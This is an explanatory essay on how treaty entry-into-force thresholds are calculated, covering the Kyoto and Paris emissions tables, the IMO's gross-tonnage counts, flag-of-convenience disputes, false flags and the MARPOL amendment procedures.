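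A fixed table also spares the depositary some questions about territory. France excluded its overseas territories from its ratification and Denmark excluded the Faroe Islands, but the UNFCCC status list still gave each country its full percentage. Without the table, somebody might have had to estimate the excluded territories' emissions and subtract them.

Fixing the shares in advance made them less accurate, because the data were 14 years old when Russia ratified. Boisson de Chazournes notes that most of the wealthy industrialised countries in Annex I had substantially increased their emissions after 1990, which the table could not reflect. It also left out emissions growth in developing countries, but current data would not have changed that because the table covered only Annex I Parties.

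Current data would not necessarily have made entry into force easier. If, for example, US emissions had risen by 20 per cent by 2004 and Russia's had fallen by 30 per cent, with everyone else's unchanged, the ratifying States' share after Russia's ratification would have been 55.5 per cent instead of 61.8. A little more growth in US emissions could then have kept the Protocol from entering into force. Russia's ratification would still have been necessary, since the share without it would have been about 43.5 per cent.

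The most common complaint about the table is that it handed Russia bargaining power. According to the 2003 article, attention was focused on Russia, whose share would be enough to meet the threshold, and Russia had suggested that it would ratify soon. It did not ratify until November 2004. Until then, the other ratifying States could not bring the Protocol into force without Russia or the United States, and Russia lost little by making them wait. Russia's power came from the high threshold combined with the US refusal to ratify, and a live count would probably have left it in the same position. The fixed table did add certainty, because Russia knew its exact weight and knew that no new statistics could reduce it.

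It is harder to show what Russia gained from its position. *Russia's Ratification of the Kyoto Climate Treaty "Historic" Says Kofi Annan* (UNFCCC, 2004) reports President Vladimir Putin's explanation that Russia had not taken the decision lightly, that the Protocol would affect its social and economic development, and that the treaty was vital for promoting international cooperation. He did not mention being paid to ratify, but a government would hardly announce that in such a statement, so his silence is weak evidence either way. The emissions arithmetic shows that Russia could have demanded something, and the date of its ratification shows that it could delay.

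The weighting does not fully explain the wait of almost seven years between adoption and Russia's deposit, because ratification can be slow even when no State has a veto. The Doha Amendment of December 2012, which set a second round of Kyoto targets, needed acceptance by three quarters of the Protocol's Parties, regardless of their emissions. According to UNFCCC's web page *The Kyoto Protocol*, that meant 144 acceptances, and 147 Parties had accepted by 28 October 2020. This took almost eight years, and the targets ran only until the end of 2020.

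The Kyoto Protocol's fixed table was possible only because 34 governments had already submitted their emissions figures. Ratification by the four governments that reported too late could not affect whether the treaty reached its required percentage. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement also relied on a published list of emissions, though it combined figures from different years. They could do this because governments had been reporting emissions under the climate convention for two decades.

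## How did the Paris Agreement count with figures from different years?

Governments adopted the Paris Agreement on 12 December 2015, and it entered into force on 4 November 2016, less than eleven months later. The Kyoto Protocol took more than seven years. Both treaties required 55 Parties and 55 per cent of a set of emissions, both had the UN Secretary-General as depositary, and the climate secretariat published a fixed table of shares for each. But the Paris table covers almost every country in the world, and some of its figures are for 1990 while others are for 2013.

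### What Article 21 requires

Under Article 21, the Agreement enters into force on the thirtieth day after at least 55 Parties to the climate convention, together accounting for "at least an estimated 55 per cent" of global greenhouse gas emissions, have deposited their instruments. The article defines the global total as the "most up-to-date amount" that Parties had communicated on or before the date of adoption, 12 December 2015, so later reports could not change it.

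The Paris percentage covers all greenhouse gases from all Parties to the convention, in the latest year that each had reported, whereas Kyoto's covered only the carbon dioxide that industrialised countries emitted in 1990. Countries convert the other gases into carbon dioxide equivalent, the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming over a set period, usually a century.

As in the Kyoto Protocol, the definition covers total emissions but not each State's share. Governments addressed this in decision 1/CP.21, which adopted the Agreement. Paragraph 104 asked the secretariat to publish the total and the percentages on its website on the day of adoption, and again in the conference report. The secretariat could use only national communications, greenhouse gas inventory reports, biennial reports and biennial update reports, all of which governments write about themselves.

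In Paris, governments agreed whose figures to use, from which documents, up to which date, and who would publish them, but they did not approve each row of the table. The table is an annex to the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twenty-first session* (2016), dated 29 January. No State could deposit an instrument until the Agreement opened for signature on 22 April, so every government had almost three months to study the shares.

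### What the table contains

The total is 37,168,339 gigagrams of carbon dioxide equivalent, so the ratifying States needed just over 20,442,586. These are some of the entries that UNFCCC published:

| Party | Emissions (gigagrams) | Share (per cent) | Year reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 7,465,862 | 20.09 | 2005 |
| United States | 6,649,700 | 17.89 | 2013 |
| Russia | 2,799,434 | 7.53 | 2013 |
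| India | 1,523,767 | 4.10 | 2000 |
| Japan | 1,407,800 | 3.79 | 2013 |
| Germany | 950,673 | 2.56 | 2013 |
| Sierra Leone | 365,107 | 0.98 | 2000 |
| Saudi Arabia | 296,060 | 0.80 | 2000 |

Forty-one States have figures for 2013. Nearly all of these States are industrialised or former Eastern-bloc countries, which must report every year. About eighty States have figures for 2000 or earlier. The oldest figures, for 1990, belong to Guatemala, Tanzania, and Trinidad and Tobago. Brunei, Equatorial Guinea, Libya, Somalia and South Sudan have no figure, so their instruments could count towards the 55 Parties but not towards the percentage of emissions.

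The secretariat could hardly have used a single year, because there was no year for which all these governments had reported. Independent researchers could have estimated emissions for one year, but governments would then have had to accept an outsider's figures over their own. The secretariat avoided that dispute by using each government's latest report. The resulting total does not describe the world's emissions in any year, and the secretariat acknowledged in a note under the table that it "does not represent an accurate estimate of global greenhouse gas emissions" and should be used only for Article 21.

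The figures also differ in method. Older reports generally counted a tonne of methane as 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the industrialised countries' inventories for 2013 counted it as 25. The secretariat left out emissions from land use and forestry, as it had for Kyoto, because many reports lacked them and the rest had used different methods.

No single State could block the Agreement, because that took more than 45 per cent of emissions. China, the United States and Russia could have blocked it together, with 45.5 per cent. If China and the United States had both refused to join, the other States would have had only 62 per cent, and Russia would have had a veto, as it did over Kyoto. China and the United States both joined on 3 September 2016, and Russia's decision then mattered much less.

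### Did the old figures change the result?

China's emissions had grown a great deal since 2005. Yeo (2016), in *Paris Agreement on climate change to 'enter into force'*, compared the table with estimates for 2014 by the Global Carbon Project, an international group of researchers. The project put China at 27 per cent of global emissions, against 20 in the table, and the United States at 15 per cent, against 18. Together the two countries had 42 per cent by the project's estimates and 38 by the table. The comparison is rough because the project's percentages are for carbon dioxide and the table counts all greenhouse gases, but that difference probably does not explain the whole seven-point gap for China.

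If the secretariat had listed China at one and a half times its 2005 emissions and left every other entry unchanged, China's share would have been about 27 per cent, and every other State's share would have fallen by about a tenth. The ratifying States would then have passed 55 per cent when India joined on 2 October 2016, instead of three days later. The old figure for China therefore probably made the threshold slightly harder to reach, but States were ratifying so quickly that it made little difference to the date.

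The use of figures from different years could have mattered more if States had joined more slowly. A table that mixes years gives too little weight to a State whose emissions have risen since its last report, and too much to one whose emissions have fallen. Rapidly growing economies tended to have older reports, which shifted weight towards the industrialised countries.

### Figures that nobody corrected

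Sierra Leone's 0.98 per cent is higher than Saudi Arabia's figure and Spain's 0.87. Its neighbours Guinea and Liberia have 0.01 and 0.02. Sierra Leone had fewer than five million people in 2000, so its figure implies emissions of more than 70 tonnes per person, compared with about 21 tonnes in the United States in 2013.

Sierra Leone's figure for 2000 looks far too high, but that doesn't prove it is wrong. Testing it fairly would require an independent estimate for the same year that covered the same gases and left out land use. If the government classed the burning of vegetation under farming, for example, its figure might reflect an unusual classification more than a mistake.

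Niue, a Pacific island with fewer than 2,500 inhabitants, is listed with emissions of 4,422 gigagrams for 1994, well above Fiji's 2,710 and equal to more than 1,700 tonnes per person. This is almost certainly a mistake, perhaps in the units. It had no practical effect, because even the inflated figure is only 0.01 per cent of the total.

The secretariat had no mandate to correct either figure. Paragraph 104 referred to the emissions that Parties had communicated, and Article 21 defines the total in the same way, so a reported figure was legally correct even if it misstated actual emissions. An official who replaced Sierra Leone's figure with a better one would have had to explain why China's was not updated too.

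### One union and twenty-eight members

The European Union is a Party to the climate convention alongside its member States, which numbered 28 in 2016. A footnote to the table gives the Union's emissions as 4,488,404 gigagrams, or 12.08 per cent, which is the sum of the members' entries. To prevent double counting, Article 21 provides that an organisation's instrument "shall not be counted as additional to those deposited by its member States".

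If all the members have joined, the rule is easy to apply, because the total includes their emissions and leaves out the Union's. The rule is less clear if the Union joins with only some of them. On a narrow reading, only the emissions of members that have deposited their own instruments count. On a broad reading, the Union's instrument also adds the emissions of the members that have not yet joined, since those emissions have not yet been counted.

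The broad reading has some support in Article 20, which allows a regional organisation to become a Party before any of its members and then places all the obligations on the organisation. It would be odd for an organisation bound by the whole treaty to have no weight toward the threshold. The narrow reading is simpler and fits the words "not be counted" better. Under it, the depositary would not have to work out how far an organisation's powers extend over the emissions of a member that has not joined.

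This question had little chance to arise under Kyoto, because all fifteen of the Union's members at the time had joined by 31 May 2002. In 2016 the Union hurried to join the Paris Agreement and did not wait for all its members to do so.

### The count on 5 October 2016

The Agreement met its first condition, 55 Parties, on 21 September, when 31 governments joined. The secretariat's online tracker then showed 60 countries and 47.76 per cent of emissions, according to the Bonn Sustainability Portal's *UNFCCC* (2016). After India and New Zealand joined, the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD, 2016) gave the total on 4 October as 63 Parties and 52.11 per cent, 2.89 points short of the 55 per cent required.

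The United Nations' *Note to correspondents in response to questions about the deposit of instruments* (2016) lists eleven instruments that arrived the next day from the European Union, seven of its members (Austria, France, Germany, Hungary, Malta, Portugal and Slovakia), Bolivia, Canada and Nepal.

The depositary's notifications do not show how the Secretary-General's office added these up. The notification of the European Union's instrument, the United Nations' *European Union* (2016), reproduces a declaration that names all 28 members, including the 21 that had not joined, but it contains no emissions figure. The most important notification, the United Nations' *Entry into Force* (2016), gives 5 October as the date on which the States met the conditions and 4 November as the date of entry into force. It quotes Article 21 but omits the share reached and the number of Parties that had joined.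 The United Nations' press release, *Paris Climate Agreement to Enter into Force on 4 November, 2016* (2016), reports that 73 countries and the European Union had joined and that their emissions exceeded the threshold, but it also omits the exact share.

The percentages reached the public through the secretariat's tracker and the press, and three different totals circulated. DW's *UN* (2016) gave 72 countries and 56.75 per cent. Reuters' *Paris climate accord to take effect; Obama hails 'historic day'* (2016) had 73 countries and 56.87 per cent. Harvey (2016), in *11 New Ratifications Trigger Paris Agreement Entry into Force*, reported 74 nations and 58.82 per cent. The table of emissions explains all three, if one assumes that the tracker's staff entered the instruments in batches and counted the Union as one Party with no emissions of its own:

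| Instruments added | Points added | Parties, including the EU | Running share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position on 4 October | | 63 | 52.11 |
| The EU, seven members and Nepal | 4.64 | 72 | 56.75 |
| Bolivia | 0.12 | 73 | 56.87 |
| Canada | 1.95 | 74 | 58.82 |

The match is exact to two decimal places, so there is little doubt that the secretariat followed the narrow reading. It counted 4.57 points for the seven members, the sum of their printed percentages, and nothing for the Union. Yeo also describes the count as including the members that had already ratified at home. On the broad reading, the Union's 12.08 points would have brought the total to 66.33. The Secretary-General did not have to endorse either reading, because his notification contained no arithmetic and both readings put the total above 55.

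Reuters mentioned Canada among the countries that had joined, but the percentage it printed did not yet include Canada's share. Anyone with the table could have quickly corrected the figure, which is one benefit of publishing the shares in advance.

### Why a rough table was good enough

The main reason is that the ratifying States, at 58.82 per cent, were 3.82 points above the threshold. It would have taken about 2.6 million gigagrams of missing emissions in countries that had not joined, nearly as much as Russia's entire entry, to bring them below it. The five States without figures could not plausibly have emitted that much. Better data would probably have widened the margin, because the two largest outdated entries, China's and India's, belonged to States that had joined. Sierra Leone had not joined by 5 October, so its 365,107 gigagrams counted only in the denominator. If its true emissions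 were nearer 10,000 gigagrams, the share that day was about 59.4 per cent.

The margin also grew quickly. By 4 November the Agreement had 100 members with 69 per cent of emissions, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Paris Agreement Reaches 100 Members* (2016). Sierra Leone, Saudi Arabia and four more members of the European Union were among those joining in the last week. By then Sierra Leone's doubtful 0.98 points were in the numerator, but they could not affect whether the threshold was met.

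Agreement on the source of the figures mattered almost as much. A government that disliked its own weight or a neighbour's could complain about the quality of the data, but it had little legal basis for a challenge, because the treaty's threshold is based on what governments had communicated by 12 December 2015. Complaining was also awkward because each government had supplied its own figure.

The word "estimated" has less effect than it may appear to. An estimated 54.9 per cent is still below an estimated 55, and the depositary cannot pick a better estimate because the next paragraph of Article 21 defines the total. The word mostly protects the count from later challenges. If a scientist later showed that the ratifying States had really emitted 54 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases, a State could hardly argue that the condition had failed, because governments had consented to rely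 on an estimate.

### If the count had been close

A narrower margin would have exposed the gaps, starting with the European one. If the seven member States had not deposited their instruments on 5 October, but the Union had done so together with Bolivia, Canada and Nepal, the total would have been 66.33 per cent on the broad reading. On the narrow reading it would have been 54.25 per cent, and the Agreement would not have entered into force. The Secretary-General would have had to choose a reading or ask the contracting States.

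Sierra Leone's entry could have decided whether the Agreement met its 55 per cent emissions threshold. If the ratifying States had included Sierra Leone and accounted for 55.2 per cent of emissions, correcting its entry to 10,000 gigagrams would have lowered their share to 54.8 per cent. If they had accounted for 54.6 per cent without Sierra Leone, the same correction would have raised their share to 55.1 per cent, because it would have reduced only the denominator. In either case, the lawful answer is fairly clear. The communicated figure stands, and the depositary announces the result. But he would be announcing that a treaty binds its members, or does not, because of a number that many of them believed to be false, which is harder to defend in public than in a legal opinion.

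The exclusion of land use is open to a stronger legal challenge than the accuracy of any entry. Article 21 refers to greenhouse gas emissions without excepting forests, and only the secretariat's note excludes them. Including land use would have given more weight to countries that were losing forest, such as Brazil and Indonesia. A State that lost a close count might have objected on this ground. The objection would probably have failed, though perhaps not quickly, because the conference had asked the secretariat for the table and the note was public before anyone ratified.

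Time was also short. Under Article 16, the Agreement's members hold their first meeting alongside the first climate conference scheduled after entry into force. The 2016 conference opened in Marrakesh on 7 November, so the last necessary instrument had to arrive by 7 October for the members to meet there. The ratifying States met the threshold on 5 October. If the Secretary-General had waited for further instruments to put a disputed count beyond doubt, and those had arrived after 7 October, the first meeting would have moved to November 2017. UNFCCC's *Entry into force of the Paris Agreement*, from April 2016, had planned for no earlier date. If he had concluded some weeks later that the States had met the threshold on 5 October, the thirty days would still have run from that date, and governments might have learned that the Agreement bound them only after it had entered into force.

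## How does the IMO work out a country's share of world shipping?

The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement used fixed tables, but the shipping conventions of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) use current figures from a private company's database. MARPOL, the 1973 convention against pollution from ships, needed 15 States whose merchant fleets made up at least half of "the gross tonnage of the world's merchant shipping". The 2004 Ballast Water Management Convention uses the same phrase but required 30 States and 35 per cent. Neither convention defines merchant shipping or specifies which statistic, publisher or date to use.

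Negotiators probably saw no need for more detail, because one London compiler had counted the world's ships for generations and the IMO had used that compiler's figures from the start.

### Why gross tonnage?

IMO conventions set rules for ships, and each flag State has to inspect and certify the ships on its own register, so the size of a State's fleet roughly indicates how much work a treaty creates for it. The number of ships would be a poor measure of that size. The South China Morning Post's *World merchant fleet hits a record of 80,665 vessels* reports that when Panama overtook Liberia as the largest register in the early 1990s, it had more than three times as many ships (5,564 against 1,611) but only 7 per cent more tonnage (57.6 million against 53.9 million). Deadweight, the weight a ship can carry, would favour tankers and ore carriers over ferries and cruise ships.

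Gross tonnage also has a single formula. Under the 1969 tonnage convention, a ship's gross tonnage is

GT = K × V, where K = 0.2 + 0.02 log₁₀ V

and V is the volume of all the ship's enclosed spaces in cubic metres. A ship with 10,000 cubic metres has a K of 0.28 and a gross tonnage of 2,800. At 100,000 cubic metres K is 0.30 and the gross tonnage is 30,000. Two surveyors working from the same drawings should get the same answer, so a government has little room to exaggerate the size of a ship. The convention has been in force since July 1982, and 159 States with 98.70 per cent of world tonnage had joined it by August 2021, according to IMO's *Status of Treaties* (2021).

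The formula does not specify which ships to count. The U.S. Maritime Administration's *Merchant Fleets of the World* (2016) covers only ocean-going ships of 1,000 gross tons and over, while the British Department for Transport's *Shipping fleet statistics notes and definitions* includes ships from 100 gross tons. When the Department later added coastal and domestic vessels that have no IMO identification number, they came to 1.8 per cent of the world fleet's gross tonnage in 2025. If the ratifying States held 35.5 per cent before such a change and none of the added vessels flew their flags, their share would fall to 34.9 per cent.

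### From the register to the treaty list

A flag State's registrar enters a ship and its tonnage in the national register, and a commercial compiler gathers these entries from around the world. According to IMO (2015), the compiler at the time, IHS Maritime & Trade, normally supplied the figures to the IMO Secretariat twice a year. The 31 December figures were used for treaties, and the 30 June figures for working out members' dues, which depend partly on fleet size.

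Member States had until 31 October each year to confirm their tonnage for the dues. They have a financial reason to be careful, since overstating their fleet increases their bill. The IMO's account includes no matching deadline for the December figures, where an overstatement costs a government nothing. The IMO sometimes releases even the June figures unchecked, because it has to set the dues by a fixed time. In 2015 it released dues figures that included unverified data, then refused to change them or use them to decide whether a treaty was in force. For a time it therefore used one set of tonnages for billing while having another verified for the ballast water treaty.

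If a State deposits its instrument in November, the IMO presumably weights it by its tonnage from the previous December, even if its fleet has changed since. The IMO does not always use the December figure, but the convention's wording allows either date. For the 2015 recount on ballast water, the Secretary-General asked for tonnage as it stood when the last three States deposited their instruments.

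The Secretariat then publishes the result. IMO's *Status of Conventions* page links to a status book, a list of ratifications by State and the treaty section of GISIS, the organisation's online information system. The summary list gives each treaty's date of entry into force, the number of States that have joined and their combined share of world tonnage to two decimal places. It does not give the fleet tonnages used to calculate that share, so a reader cannot repeat the calculation from the list alone.

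S&P Global (2025) put the world fleet in June 2025 at 112,495 ships and about 1.67 billion gross tonnage. The smallest step in a share given to two decimal places, one hundredth of a percentage point, is therefore about 167,000 gross tonnage, which is less than the tonnage of a single container ship of the largest class.

### Who owns the figures, and who can check them?

The database goes back to Lloyd's Register, a London society that has surveyed and classed ships since the eighteenth century and long published the standard statistics on the world fleet. The society's maritime data business later passed to IHS, which merged with Markit. The U.S. Maritime Administration credited its 2016 fleet table to "IHS Markit Lloyds Maritime Database Files". S&P Global absorbed IHS Markit in 2022, and EMSA, the European Union's maritime safety agency, credits both S&P Global and IHS Markit for the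 ship types in its report on the world fleet. Lloyd's List, the shipping newspaper, belongs to a different company.

The IMO has published little about the terms on which it gets its shipping data. Its 2015 statement doesn't give the price, the length of the contract or who is responsible for errors. The database is a commercial product, so a small government that doubts the world total must pay for access, find another source or accept the Secretariat's figure.

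Britain's Department for Transport buys world fleet data by open competition, and in April 2022 the contract went from IHS to a rival called Sea/. The department's world figures from December 2022 onwards come from a different company than the earlier ones. If the IMO changed supplier while a treaty was just short of its threshold, the new supplier's coverage could raise the share past the threshold, or lower it, without any ship changing flag.

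The errors may well be small for most States. British statisticians compared their own register with the commercial data as of 31 December and found very similar tonnages once they excluded fishing vessels from the commercial data. Most of the largest ships appeared in both sources. But the British register is well kept, so the comparison provides little evidence about registers with weaker records. It is also a small part of the world fleet, with 8.7 million gross tonnage at the end of 2025, or about half of one per cent.

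### Shares that move when nobody joins

Because the IMO updates its figures, the share of world shipping held by a treaty's parties changes even if its membership does not. The IMO's lists of February 2017 and August 2021 show how much that share can change.

| Treaty | States, 2017 | Share, 2017 | States, 2021 | Share, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for nuclear cargo (1971) | 17 | 17.81 | 17 | 19.42 |
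| Fishing vessel safety protocol (1993) | 17 | 17.53 | 17 | 19.05 |
| Regional agreement on ferry stability (1996) | 12 | 5.59 | 12 | 5.03 |
| Search and rescue (1979) | 108 | 80.84 | 113 | 80.37 |
| Liability to passengers, protocol (2002) | 27 | 44.54 | 31 | 43.87 |
| Liability to passengers (1974) | 25 | 32.05 | 24 | 33.80 |

Five more States joined the search and rescue convention, but its share of world tonnage fell by almost half a percentage point because the new members had small fleets and fleets elsewhere grew faster. The 1974 passenger convention's share rose by 1.75 percentage points even though it lost a member. Where the number of States stayed the same, one could have left and another joined, but that is unlikely to explain all the changes in share in the first three rows.

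All but one of these treaties were already in force, so the drift had no legal effect on them. For a treaty that has not yet met its tonnage threshold, a drift of 1.5 percentage points over four years could matter more than the accession of several small maritime States.

Countries with large ship registers affect a treaty's share of world tonnage the most. Panama held 18.02 per cent of world tonnage in October 2016, according to IMO (2016), and its accession to the ballast water treaty that month raised the treaty's share from about 35 to 53.28 per cent. Many of the ships counted as Panama's had owners who lived far from the country. Almost sixty years earlier, the International Court of Justice was asked whether such a fleet should count as Panama's.

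### Liberia, Panama and the "largest ship-owning nations"

The question arose over seats on the Maritime Safety Committee. The convention that set up the IMO, under its original name, gave the committee fourteen members, at least eight of which had to be "the largest ship-owning nations". At the organisation's first Assembly, in January 1959, delegates had a Lloyd's Register list of members' fleets, in which Liberia was third and Panama eighth. The Assembly voted against both and gave seats to France and West Germany, which ranked ninth and tenth.

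Most of the ships in the Liberian and Panamanian registers belonged to foreigners, many of them Americans and Greeks who wanted lower taxes and cheaper crews. European governments with large fleets argued that a country does not own ships merely because they fly its flag. They wanted the Assembly to look at beneficial ownership, meaning the nationality of the people who ultimately controlled the ships and took the profit. They also said that the Assembly had to have some choice, because it was to "elect" the committee from nations with an important interest in maritime safety. Liberia and Panama, with American support, answered that the convention already determined the members and the Assembly only had to follow the list.

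The Assembly asked the Court whether it had constituted the committee properly. In June 1960, the Court advised by nine votes to five that it had not.

The Court held that the Assembly had to elect the eight largest ship-owning nations to the committee. The drafters had meant to give these nations a leading part in it, and the provision would have been meaningless if the Assembly could pass over the country with the third-largest fleet. A nation with one of the eight largest fleets necessarily had an important interest in maritime safety, so the Assembly had no separate test to apply.

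The Court then decided that "ship-owning" referred to registered tonnage. It relied partly on the convention's own entry-into-force clause, which required seven States to have fleets of at least a million tons each. The depositary could hardly have been expected to trace the shareholders behind each of those fleets. Another reason was that the same Assembly had tied members' dues to registered tonnage, so Liberia would have paid as a large shipping nation while being refused a seat as one. The Court also pointed to general maritime practice and to the advantage of a test that was certain and easy to apply. Several governments had relied on the rule, then recently written into the Convention on the High Seas, that there must be a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag State. The Court found it unnecessary to examine that argument, because registered tonnage alone decided the ranking.

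The opinion did not itself seat Liberia or Panama, but the Assembly accepted it and in 1961 dissolved the old committee and elected a new one. The committee is now open to all members, so the original dispute no longer arises.

Advisory opinions do not bind governments, and this one concerned only one article of one convention. But the case for using registered tonnage is stronger for treaty thresholds than it was for committee seats, because a flag State that ratifies has to enforce the treaty on its ships, wherever their owners live. If Greece ratified and Liberia did not, a Greek owner's Liberian-flagged tanker would sail under Liberian certificates. Counting it for Greece would mean counting a ship that no member of the treaty had undertaken to inspect as flag State. Ownership is also much harder to establish than registration. A ship may belong to a company in one country whose shares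 belong to a trust in another, while a manager in a third runs it, and a depositary would have to decide which of them was the owner.

Counting by flag gives great weight to governments that have few shipping companies of their own. That weight can shift quickly because an owner can change a ship's flag in days. The British register lost 12 per cent of its tonnage in 2025.

### Two treaties that named their statistics

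Two shipping treaties negotiated under the United Nations' trade arm, UNCTAD, left their depositary, the UN Secretary-General, much less to decide.

Article 49 of the 1974 code of conduct for liner conferences, the cartels that fixed freight rates on regular cargo routes, takes the tonnage for the code's 25 per cent threshold from table 2 of Lloyd's Register of Shipping's *Statistical Tables* for 1973. It counts only general cargo ships and container ships, and it leaves out the United States' reserve fleet and the American and Canadian ships on the Great Lakes. Oil tankers don't count, which makes sense for a treaty about scheduled cargo services and would have greatly reduced Liberia's share.

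The code entered into force in October 1983, six months after the last necessary deposit. The table was ten years old by then, and container shipping had grown rapidly since, but there was no doubt about which year's figures to use.

The 1986 UN Convention on Conditions for Registration of Ships includes the tonnage statistics in the treaty itself. For entry into force, Article 19 requires 40 States that together have 25 per cent of world tonnage. The tonnage comes from Annex III, which lists merchant fleets as of 1 July 1985 and covers ships of 500 gross register tons and over. Because this list is part of the treaty, unlike Kyoto's emissions table, correcting an error in it would involve the States that adopted it.

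The convention tried to strengthen the link between ships and their flag States that the Court had declined to examine in 1960. It has never entered into force, and its annex still measures fleets as they stood in 1985. When Liberia joined in 2005, it was counted at the size of its 1985 fleet, then the largest in the world. The Marshall Islands has one of today's three largest registers but had almost no international register in 1985, so its accession would add almost nothing. If the required 40 States ever reach 25 per cent of the 1985 fleet, they could hold a far larger or smaller share of the current one.

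A named table of fixed shares suits a treaty that States expect to join quickly. IMO conventions can take more than a decade to reach their thresholds, so updated shares are easier to defend there. IMO drafters could still have named the compiler and the date without fixing the shares, for instance by referring to the compiler's latest figures as at 31 December before each deposit.

### Ships under false flags

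A count by flag depends on knowing which State has registered each ship, which has become less certain since 2025. Tankers that carry sanctioned oil increasingly sail under false flags. Some claim to belong to a genuine register that never registered them, and others carry certificates from fake registries that criminals run through websites imitating a maritime authority. According to The Maritime Executive's *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions* (2026), the IMO's list of falsely flagged ships grew from 470 at the end of 2025 to 580 by the middle of 2026. PortNews' *IMO lists 587 ships under false flags* (2026) put the number at 587 in November and reported that nearly 40 member States had complained of unauthorised use of their flags.

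Counts for individual flags have changed sharply after checks. Ekonomichna Pravda's *Міжнародна морська організація нарахувала 529 суден під фальшивими прапорами*, a Ukrainian report on the IMO Secretariat's findings, gives several examples. Benin first reported 33 ships falsely flying its flag, then reduced the figure to 13. Landlocked Malawi's number fell from 27 to eight. The Gambia found forged certificates, removed 72 ships from its register and suspended new registrations.

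The 587 ships would make up 0.5 per cent of the world total if they were of average size for the world fleet, about 14,800 gross tonnage each, and about 1 per cent if all were tankers of average size. No State's fleet should include them, so they do not belong in the numerator of any treaty. Whether they belong in the denominator is less clear, because a ship with forged papers is still a merchant ship and "the world's merchant shipping" arguably includes it. If the compiler removed these ships because they had no valid flag, every genuine register's share would rise slightly. If they made up 1 per cent of the total, removing them would raise a 34.8 per cent share held by ratifying States to just under 35.2 per cent, enough to pass a 35 per cent threshold.

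A single small flag accounts for very little tonnage. If the 72 ships that the Gambia removed were of average size for the world fleet, their combined gross tonnage would be about a million, or 0.06 per cent of the world total. That would matter only in an extremely close count, though there has already been one in shipping.

Ship & Bunker's *IMO Calls for Coordinated Action Against Fraudulent Ship Registries* (2026) explains that the IMO corrects a false flag in its ship database only when somebody reports it. A year-end count will therefore include some ships under false flags that nobody has reported yet. Other ships move to a real register once their false flag becomes known. Windward, which sells ship-tracking data and so has an interest in the problem looking serious, counted about 60 tankers that moved to Russia's flag in the first half of 2026. These are genuine registrations, so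 they add to Russia's tonnage.

No binding international rules govern how a State registers ships. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Major Reform of Ship Registration Process* (2026) describes guidelines on checking a ship's identity and ownership, which the IMO's Legal Committee approved in April 2026. The guidelines are advisory, so a careless registry can ignore them and its figures would still go into the count.

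### Tonnage as a way to stop amendments

Tonnage also counts after a convention is in force, because Parties with enough of it can block amendments. The IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee amends MARPOL's technical annexes by tacit acceptance, under which silence counts as consent. States have at least ten months to object. An amendment fails if objections come from one third of the Parties, or from Parties with half of the world's gross tonnage. Otherwise, it enters into force six months after the objection period ends.

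This procedure was disputed during negotiations over the Net-Zero Framework, proposed rules that would limit the greenhouse gas intensity of ships' fuel and charge ships that exceed the limit. The committee approved a draft in April 2025 and met that October to adopt it. According to Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules*, the United States asked the committee two days before the expected vote to use explicit acceptance instead, under which two thirds of the Parties must confirm in writing. MARPOL lets the committee choose explicit acceptance when it adopts an amendment, and also requires the accepting Parties to hold at least half of world tonnage.

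The change would have reversed the effect of doing nothing. MARPOL Annex VI, which the framework would amend, has 108 Parties with 97 per cent of world tonnage, according to the IMO. If the count covers those Parties, the two procedures work out like this:

| | Tacit acceptance | Explicit acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Number of States that can stop the amendment | 36 that object | 37 that stay silent |
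| Tonnage that can stop the amendment | 50 per cent, from Parties that object | More than 47 per cent, from Parties that stay silent |

The numbers in the two columns are almost the same, but a government has to make a decision to object and doesn't have to make one to stay silent. The difference between 50 and 47 arises because the denominator, world tonnage, includes ships of States outside Annex VI, whose governments can neither object nor accept. Counting these ships makes the tonnage threshold harder to reach, whether it is for objections under tacit acceptance or for acceptances under explicit acceptance.

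American delegates argued that such a divisive measure deserved the slower procedure of explicit acceptance, and called tacit acceptance a way to stifle debate. Most of the countries that spoke wanted to keep tacit acceptance, and their supporters in the industry stressed timing. *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by BIMCO, a large association of shipowners, points out that the draft contained fixed dates starting just after the sixteen months would have ended. Under explicit acceptance, some of those dates might have passed before the rules took effect. The committee never voted on the procedure. It passed a Saudi motion to adjourn the meeting for a year.

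Even if the supporters had won, States with more than half of registered tonnage could have overturned the result by objecting in writing afterwards, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*. The United States could have contributed little to that total itself, since its ocean-going fleet in 2016 was 9.4 million gross tonnage, well under 1 per cent of the world's. It would have needed the States with big registers, which count for so much because tonnage is counted by flag.

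Schuler (2026) reported in *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback* that by May 2026 the American government was naming Liberia and Panama among its partners. The two countries had backed the study of rival proposals, which is a much weaker commitment than promising to object to an adopted text. Even with Panama at its 2016 share of 18 per cent, objectors would need another 32 points to reach half, which would require most of the other large registers. MARPOL also does not specify whose fleet figures the IMO would use, or for what date, if objections came close to half.

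That count is still some way off. Governments ended their talks in London on 4 December 2026 without adopting the framework, and WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026) reported that they had postponed the decision to 2027. According to Libnanews' *Maritimer Transport* (2026), the committee asked for a new legal draft, is due to meet on 8 April and from 11 to 14 October, and may resume the adjourned session on 15 October. The proposed date for entry into force has slipped to 2029. The period for objections cannot begin until the committee adopts a text.

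## Why did the Ballast Water Management Convention miss its threshold in 2015?

The convention missed its threshold because the 47 States that had joined by the end of November 2015 had 34.35 per cent of world tonnage, short of the 35 per cent required. The IMO established this only after a check that ran into 2016. Until then, unverified figures had suggested that the threshold might just have been met.

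Ships take on ballast water to stay stable, and it can carry organisms that invade the waters where it is later discharged. The 2004 convention requires ships to manage this water to avoid spreading these organisms, which for most ships means installing a treatment system, according to IMO (2016). Under Article 18, the convention enters into force twelve months after it has been joined by at least 30 States whose combined merchant fleets "constitute not less than thirty-five percent" of the world's gross tonnage.

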